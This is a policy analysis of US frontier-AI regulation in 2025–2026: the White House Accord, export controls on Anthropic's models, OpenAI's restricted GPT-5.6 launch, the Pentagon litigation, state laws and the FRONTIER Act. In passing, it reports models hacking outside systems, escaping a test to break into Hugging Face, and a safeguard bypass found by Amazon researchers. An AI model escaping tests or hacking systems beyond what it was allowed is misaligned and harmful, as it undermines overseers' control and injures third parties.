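By September the White House was again emphasising self-regulation. On the 29th, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It followed a series of incidents in which companies' models had hacked outside systems. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort.

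The Accord has no penalties. Amodei, who signed it, disagreed publicly with Sacks, who advises Trump, about what it had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text is consistent with both views because it says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

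An accord also cannot protect companies from existing laws. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development. Congress could create an antitrust exemption by statute, but a president cannot create one by signing a voluntary pledge. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force that would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so the policy might change again in early 2027.

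### Chip exports

The same pattern appears in controls on the chips that developers use to train and run models. The Commerce Department decides what Nvidia, the main supplier, may sell, and it has changed those decisions repeatedly without any new statute.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, with most requirements due to take effect on 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Companies that had spent four months preparing for the caps no longer needed to, and they had no replacement rule to prepare for.

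Policy on sales to China was even less stable. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits the Biden administration set in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed a deal giving the government 15% of the revenue. In December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip.

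Even this clear permission did not quickly lead to sales. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department tightened the controls again with an interim rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

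Members of Congress now want to take some of these decisions away from the executive branch. Lawmakers from both parties have been trying to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill, and the House's Republican Speaker and Democratic leader both support including them. The revised text of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. If the ban passed, Nvidia would lose the chance to sell those chips to China but could plan with much more certainty.

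### Were the aims constant?

One could argue that this overstates the instability, because the government's aims stayed the same and only its methods changed. CSIS argues that worries about Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. Biden, too, had listed American leadership in AI among the goals of his order. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in September 2026, as calls for regulation grew after the hacks, Trump wrote that he would not stifle AI's growth and would keep the country ahead of China. On this view, a developer could have planned around the government's aims and ignored the changes in its methods.

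A developer that had done so would have correctly expected Trump to revoke Biden's reporting duties, keep the June review voluntary and answer the September incidents with a pledge instead of a licence. The objection is fairly strong for the formal policies that Trump put his name to.

The goal of AI "leadership" can justify opposite decisions. Biden wrote in his order that effective leadership includes pioneering safeguards, and Trump revoked that order as a barrier to leadership. The Trump administration restricted the H20 to deny China computing power, and within three months Lutnick was defending sales of the chip as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both arguments are reasonable enough, so Nvidia could not have decided whether to keep making the chip just by knowing the administration's aim.

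The method a president chooses often matters most to a company about to release a model. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on the afternoon of 12 June 2026. Only a day earlier, a developer could have reasoned that a president intent on beating China would not stop an American company from selling its best model, and could have cited the order he signed on 2 June as evidence.

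## When officials decide model by model

Regulation is discretionary when officials decide individual cases without published criteria. On 12 June 2026, Fable 5 failed to meet a standard that the Commerce Department had never published, so Anthropic could not have looked it up. A law that bans every model above a certain size is not discretionary, however harsh, and neither is an inspection against a public checklist.

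Discretion creates uncertainty even when officials are usually lenient. Suppose one country delays every launch of a frontier model by ten days. In a second country, officials decide model by model, and out of every 100 they let 90 launch on time, delay eight by two weeks and delay two by 90 days. The average delay in the second country is only (8 × 14 + 2 × 90) ÷ 100, or about three days. But a developer in the first country can add ten days to its schedule and promise customers a date. In the second, it needs a margin of two weeks to be 95% sure of keeping that promise, and 90 days to be 99% sure.

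That developer at least knows the odds, but a real one has to estimate them from other companies' cases, which is difficult when officials write private letters and give few reasons. In the summer of 2026, frontier developers could learn from two restricted launches and an earlier dispute over a Pentagon contract, in which officials used similar discretion against a supplier.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

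Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations to help them defend their software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

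Officials first asked Amodei to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Lau and colleagues report that he refused. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the flaw. David Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It later tested several less capable models, including its own and OpenAI's, and found that they could also find these vulnerabilities.

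The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the regulations the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, such as Russia and China. The letter covered nearly every foreign national and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

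It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that access still gives away some of the technology, because a determined user can train a rival model on a large number of the original's replies, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument weak, because the rules do not count potential access as a release.

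Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the department. He thinks its legal position was at least plausible, since replies that help people build cyberattack tools might themselves be controlled technology. But he adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently thought existing law might not cover it.

The government's conditions for lifting the controls changed during the talks. White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June, without that guarantee, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories. He left Fable 5 blocked, although it had more safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s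 Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology broadly available, but could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the officials.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, so Anthropic could do everything it had promised and still lose its licence-free status.

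Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that had led to the controls, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this.

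Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. TechSpot describes Legion as a San Jose start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers. The company asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive, which it said was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some national security sanctions.

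The department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. Courts often dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, but they sometimes hear one if the agency could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick's letter would help Legion argue that the department could. Unless a court or Congress settles the question, developers will not know whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

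### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve individual customers. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies.

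OpenAI agreed to this at the request of the White House, which was worried about GPT-5.6's hacking ability. No law required it, and OpenAI received no letter like Anthropic's. OpenAI judged that the model was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level in the company's safety framework.

It is unclear how much control officials had over the customer list. Axios reported that the government had approved the companies on it. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

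CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. The company launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that there had been any clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

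Both accounts may be literally true. OpenAI did not legally need permission, but it waited until officials were satisfied. But the denial makes the episode less useful to other developers. If officials never made a decision, they have no reasoning to publish and no standard for the next company to meet.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. That autumn, the two began discussing a wider deployment of Anthropic's Claude models, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of them. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

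On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A company preparing to be excluded would have looked for new customers, but one preparing to be forced to supply the Pentagon would have kept capacity free for it.

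Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The government said it acted because it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

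Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. It won the Californian case on 27 August. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process before acting, and that Hegseth had exceeded the statute at issue. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Officials first argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but by the time of the ruling they accepted that it could not.

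Lin gave weight to how officials had behaved, and thought that nobody who really feared sabotage would act that way. Right after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing sensitive work with the Mythos model, and according to Lau and colleagues, the NSA reportedly kept access to it under a waiver.

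On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

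The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, but Lin rejected the much wider boycott. The judges considered largely the same history but disagreed about whether officials had good reason to distrust Anthropic.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the Washington case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation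 while it considered the case. Anthropic had warned of cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, it will have gone most of a year or longer without a suspension.

### The unpublished review framework

When OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June, it said that companies had been told of a review scheme but not its details. The June order had given agencies until 1 August to work out the details. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agencies sent a draft to frontier developers for comment in July. On 4 August the agencies went through the draft in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies.

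*August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes the finished framework from press reports, since the White House has not published it and reportedly will not. The framework covers only closed models that meet a classified threshold for hacking ability and that officials consider a national security risk. The government asks for up to 30 days' access to these models before release. Open models, including Chinese ones, are exempt however capable they are.

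For the companies at the meeting, the framework is an improvement on the situation in June. They can ask where the threshold is and plan for a review of 30 days at most. A start-up, an investor or a hospital that wants to build on the next model can't do either. Outsiders also can't check what happens if a model does badly, or whether officials may ask for more time.

The exemption for open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Officials could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The government may have exempted open models because it accepted that a voluntary American scheme would not reach Chinese developers. The exemption now gives developers a small extra incentive to publish their weights.

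In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was also considering an independent body to vet models, similar to the industry-run regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers were commenting on a different scheme at the time.

### The case for deciding case by case

The government's best argument for deciding model by model is that it is faster than making a rule. A rule with a public proposal and a comment period takes months, and Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic, when officials heard about the flaw. If Sacks was right about how serious the flaw was, waiting would have been reckless. Officials also had little experience to base a rule on. The hacking abilities that worried them had become public only in April, and a threshold set then might have been badly wrong by June.

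Events in July made their general worry more credible. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic admitted that its own models had hacked three companies during testing. But the June controls, which restricted who could use a finished product, would not have prevented these incidents. The incidents happened inside the developers' own tests, and reviewers later traced most of the Hugging Face activity to a model that OpenAI had never released.

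Secrecy can also be defended, because if officials published their hacking tests, attackers would learn which abilities the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether this was the White House's reason. The argument also applies to only part of what the White House is withholding. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus, pass mark and appeals procedure. Officials could likewise publish who decides, how long a review may take and what a developer can do about a bad result.

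In the Pentagon's case, the government was a customer, and customers normally choose their suppliers without publishing criteria. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty. Commanders could not be sure that a critical tool would work if its maker kept a say over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. It does not explain why a contractor should have had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

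### The case against

Critics complained most about the missing criteria. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, asked in The National, "What factors are they using?" Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He had a stake in the issue because he was about to join OpenAI, but he also called the administration's security concerns entirely legitimate. The terms for Fable 5 changed from an impossible guarantee to a new filter and some promises, which supports his claim that the requirements change.

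Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, blamed this on a lack of preparation. He told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had hired no experts and done no groundwork, and that their decisions were "opaque, almost vibes-based". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) adds that officials had no proportionate remedies. They could put private pressure on a company or use emergency export controls, with little in between. An agency with the power to order a fix within ten days might not have needed to take Fable 5 offline.

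Anthropic has proposed criteria of its own with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score each way around a model's safeguards on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker would need to put in
- how easily other people could find it

On this scale the Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic designed the scale after its own dispute, and a government might well weight the points differently, but developers could at least argue about a published score.

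The charge of selective treatment is more doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that nobody had explained why the department had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Two weeks later, however, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was no longer the only target. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after one, perhaps partly because Altman agreed and Amodei refused.

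Companies also feared retaliation. An adviser to several frontier developers told Politico, according to The Next Web, that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Two months later, a federal judge found that the government had punished one of them for its public statements. The appeals court was not persuaded, but the full court may still rule differently. Until then, a general counsel would probably be cautious about criticising the Commerce Department.

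Some of the strongest opposition came from people who usually support the administration. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had backed its lighter approach, wrote that the controls greatly increased central control over advanced computing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government now had a "kill-switch" it could use on American AI companies whenever somebody reported a vulnerability. Because all software has vulnerabilities, officials would always have grounds to use it.

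### Does voluntary review stay voluntary?

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) called this the real question for the industry after the June controls. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that officials had chosen a voluntary framework and then bypassed it ten days later with export controls, their fastest and least accountable power.

A developer may cooperate even if it isn't certain that refusing would bring export controls. Suppose cooperating delays a launch by 13 days, about the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, and a day of delay hurts the developer as much as a day offline. If export controls would last 18 days, as they did for Fable 5, cooperating is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of controls by more than 13 ÷ 18, or about 72 percentage points. But on 12 June nobody knew that the controls would last 18 days. A company that expected 90 days would cooperate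 if doing so lowered the chance by more than 13 ÷ 90, or about 14 points. Uncertainty about how long a penalty will last can therefore make a request hard to refuse, even if officials rarely impose the penalty.

The calculation depends on how much cooperation helps, and that is unclear. Anthropic received the letter despite weeks of joint testing. OpenAI also cooperated and was able to launch publicly within two weeks. From these two cases, a developer can't tell whether cooperation protected OpenAI or whether no one happened to report a flaw in GPT-5.6 at the wrong moment.

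Whether model-by-model decisions amount to licensing depends on how licensing is defined. A typical licensing law bans a product until an agency approves it, but also gives the applicant some protection.

| | Typical licensing law | Controls on Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law ban release without permission? | Yes | Yes, to foreign nationals | No | No |
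| Can a developer find out the criteria? | Yes, they are public | No | No | Partly, from officials |
| Is there a time limit? | Usually | No | No | 30 days |
| Can a developer challenge a refusal in court? | Yes | Possibly, on limited grounds | Probably not, since officials say they decided nothing | Probably not under the order itself |

The controls on Fable 5 were legally a licence requirement. The White House is right that the GPT-5.6 preview was not, but its practical effect on OpenAI was close to that of a licence requirement, without the usual protections. A company that is refused a formal licence can demand reasons and sue, but one that has "voluntarily" held back its product has no refusal to challenge in court.

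The August framework could turn out to be voluntary in practice. Developers might choose it for the early warning and free security testing, much as they let CAISI test their models before anyone threatened them. The best evidence of whether it is voluntary would be the response to a refusal. If a developer declined a review, launched a covered model and heard nothing from the Commerce Department, others would learn that they could do the same. Amodei's refusal in June is the closest case so far, and the export controls followed. But withdrawing a model already on sale, which he refused to do, is a much larger concession than giving 30 days' early access.

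## State laws, federal preemption and the new Congress

A frontier developer may be unsure which government will make its rules in two years, even if it knows what current laws require. California already regulates these companies, New York will from 1 January 2027, and most of Illinois's duties start a year after that. Since 2025 the White House, federal agencies and members of Congress have been trying to displace state AI laws. No statute or court ruling had done so by early December 2026, so developers still have to prepare for state duties that Congress might cancel before they begin.

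### Three similar state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models and tell state officials about critical safety incidents (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer that started preparing for the December text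 probably wasted some of the work.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). They copied most of the bill from the other two states' laws but added an annual outside audit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The legislators had moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, which leaves some time to write those standards.

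| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do the main duties start? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Which models count as frontier models? | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Which developers have the most duties? | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What is the usual deadline for reporting an incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
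| Is there an annual outside audit? | No | No | Yes |

A developer that reported every incident within 72 hours and hired an auditor each year would meet most of the three states' requirements. Legislators estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The usual complaint about a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws is fairly weak so far for frontier developers.

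The states could still diverge. New York's financial regulator has broad power to add rules, though Davis Polk notes it may accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and their legislatures may not copy California as closely as New York did.

### Attempts to displace state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it is displacing. If it doesn't, a court may still find a conflict, for example because a company cannot obey both laws at once. But preemption requires a federal law, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models.

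In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of that year's budget bill. States that enforced AI laws would have lost federal funding, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) by Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and opposes preemption. Congress can attach such conditions to federal funding, within limits. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Republicans circulated new preemption language that November, as reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed.

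Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, through the lawsuits and funding conditions in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. The Justice Department's task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

The funding conditions also have limits, because agencies can generally impose only those that Congress has authorised. Trump aimed the conditions at broadband money that states don't need for building networks, and told agencies to consider attaching them to their other grants too, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

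In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill much like California's law. The letter had no legal force, but it may have helped defeat the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill, so developers cannot assume that Utah will leave frontier AI unregulated.

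The March 2026 framework, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", has no legal force at all.

In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about preemption. The statement relies on the theory, set out in Trump's order, that a state law may push developers to alter truthful answers and so deceive their users, which federal law forbids. The FTC proposed that a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

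A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. EPIC argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law in this way. Even if a court accepted the preemption theory, it would apply poorly to the three frontier laws, because they mostly require plans and reports and don't regulate a model's answers.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, though not one aimed at frontier models. As National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains, it covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, rent to them or lend them money. It put duties on both the companies that build these systems and those that use them.

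The duties in Colorado's AI law were due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department then sued to stop the law. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new start date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

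A company that began preparing in 2024 therefore had to plan for two start dates and then for a different law. The changes mostly reduced its obligations, but the company could not have known that when it hired compliance staff.

It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed to Colorado's rewrite of its AI law. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the first postponement came before Trump's order. No court ruled on the suits before the rewrite, so the Justice Department's arguments remain untested. The department can use them against another state, where developers would have no precedent to consult. Colorado had already replaced the law when the FTC used it as its example in July.

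### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle most of these questions with a statute. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Its federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress had passed the draft in early 2027, the preemption and the federal duties would both have lapsed in early 2030, under a new president, and the old state rules might not have returned unchanged.

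Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

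The sponsors divided the draft into smaller bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
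- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough.

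"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets this standard, so this duty is probably the hardest to predict. The thresholds are easier to plan around because officials could raise them but not lower them, and would have to give 180 days' notice.

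The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has four steps:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and has to produce the evidence for the order.
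4. If the Secretary makes a written finding that the risk exists, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a fresh finding each time.

Every order must state the conditions for ending it. That requirement would have helped Anthropic in June, when the government's conditions for restoring Fable 5 kept changing. But a provisional order can last more than twice the 18 days Fable 5 was offline, and during that time a court could hear only constitutional challenges.

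No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill seems to leave officials free to act on lesser risks under other laws. For example, they could presumably still use export controls if they thought a flaw would help hackers without endangering 50 people or $1 billion of property, as may well have been the case with Fable 5.

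The July bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. They could still pass general laws, protect children, and regulate the companies and people who use AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

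The word "new" might mean any duty beyond the federal ones, as the summary implies, or only duties that states create after Congress acts, which would not affect SB 53. The preemption of incident-reporting rules also covers models of any size, although the federal duty to report applies only above 10²⁶ operations. States therefore could not require developers of smaller models to report incidents, even though Congress would not require it either. *California SB 53* (2025) expressly left open the possibility of further legislation on smaller companies' models.

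Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to the bill's timing in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. States would lose their powers immediately, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. Developers would not have to publish their federal safety frameworks until at least a year after the bill became law. In the meantime, large developers would have few binding safety duties from any government.

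### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and have some reason to act on AI. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, won a seat in the House.

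Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may now pass frontier AI laws, and if the FRONTIER Act passes, state attorneys general could sue developers under it.

Trahan began rewriting the bill after the election. On 19 November she released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which developers let AI do most of the work of building the next model. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She has not published the full text.

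Other members of Congress have their own proposals:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public from its risks.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, would make companies keep a way to shut down their AI systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
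- The Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce, would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Senator Mark Warner, would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models.
- The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released in March, would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

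These bills disagree even about which department could order a developer to shut down a model.

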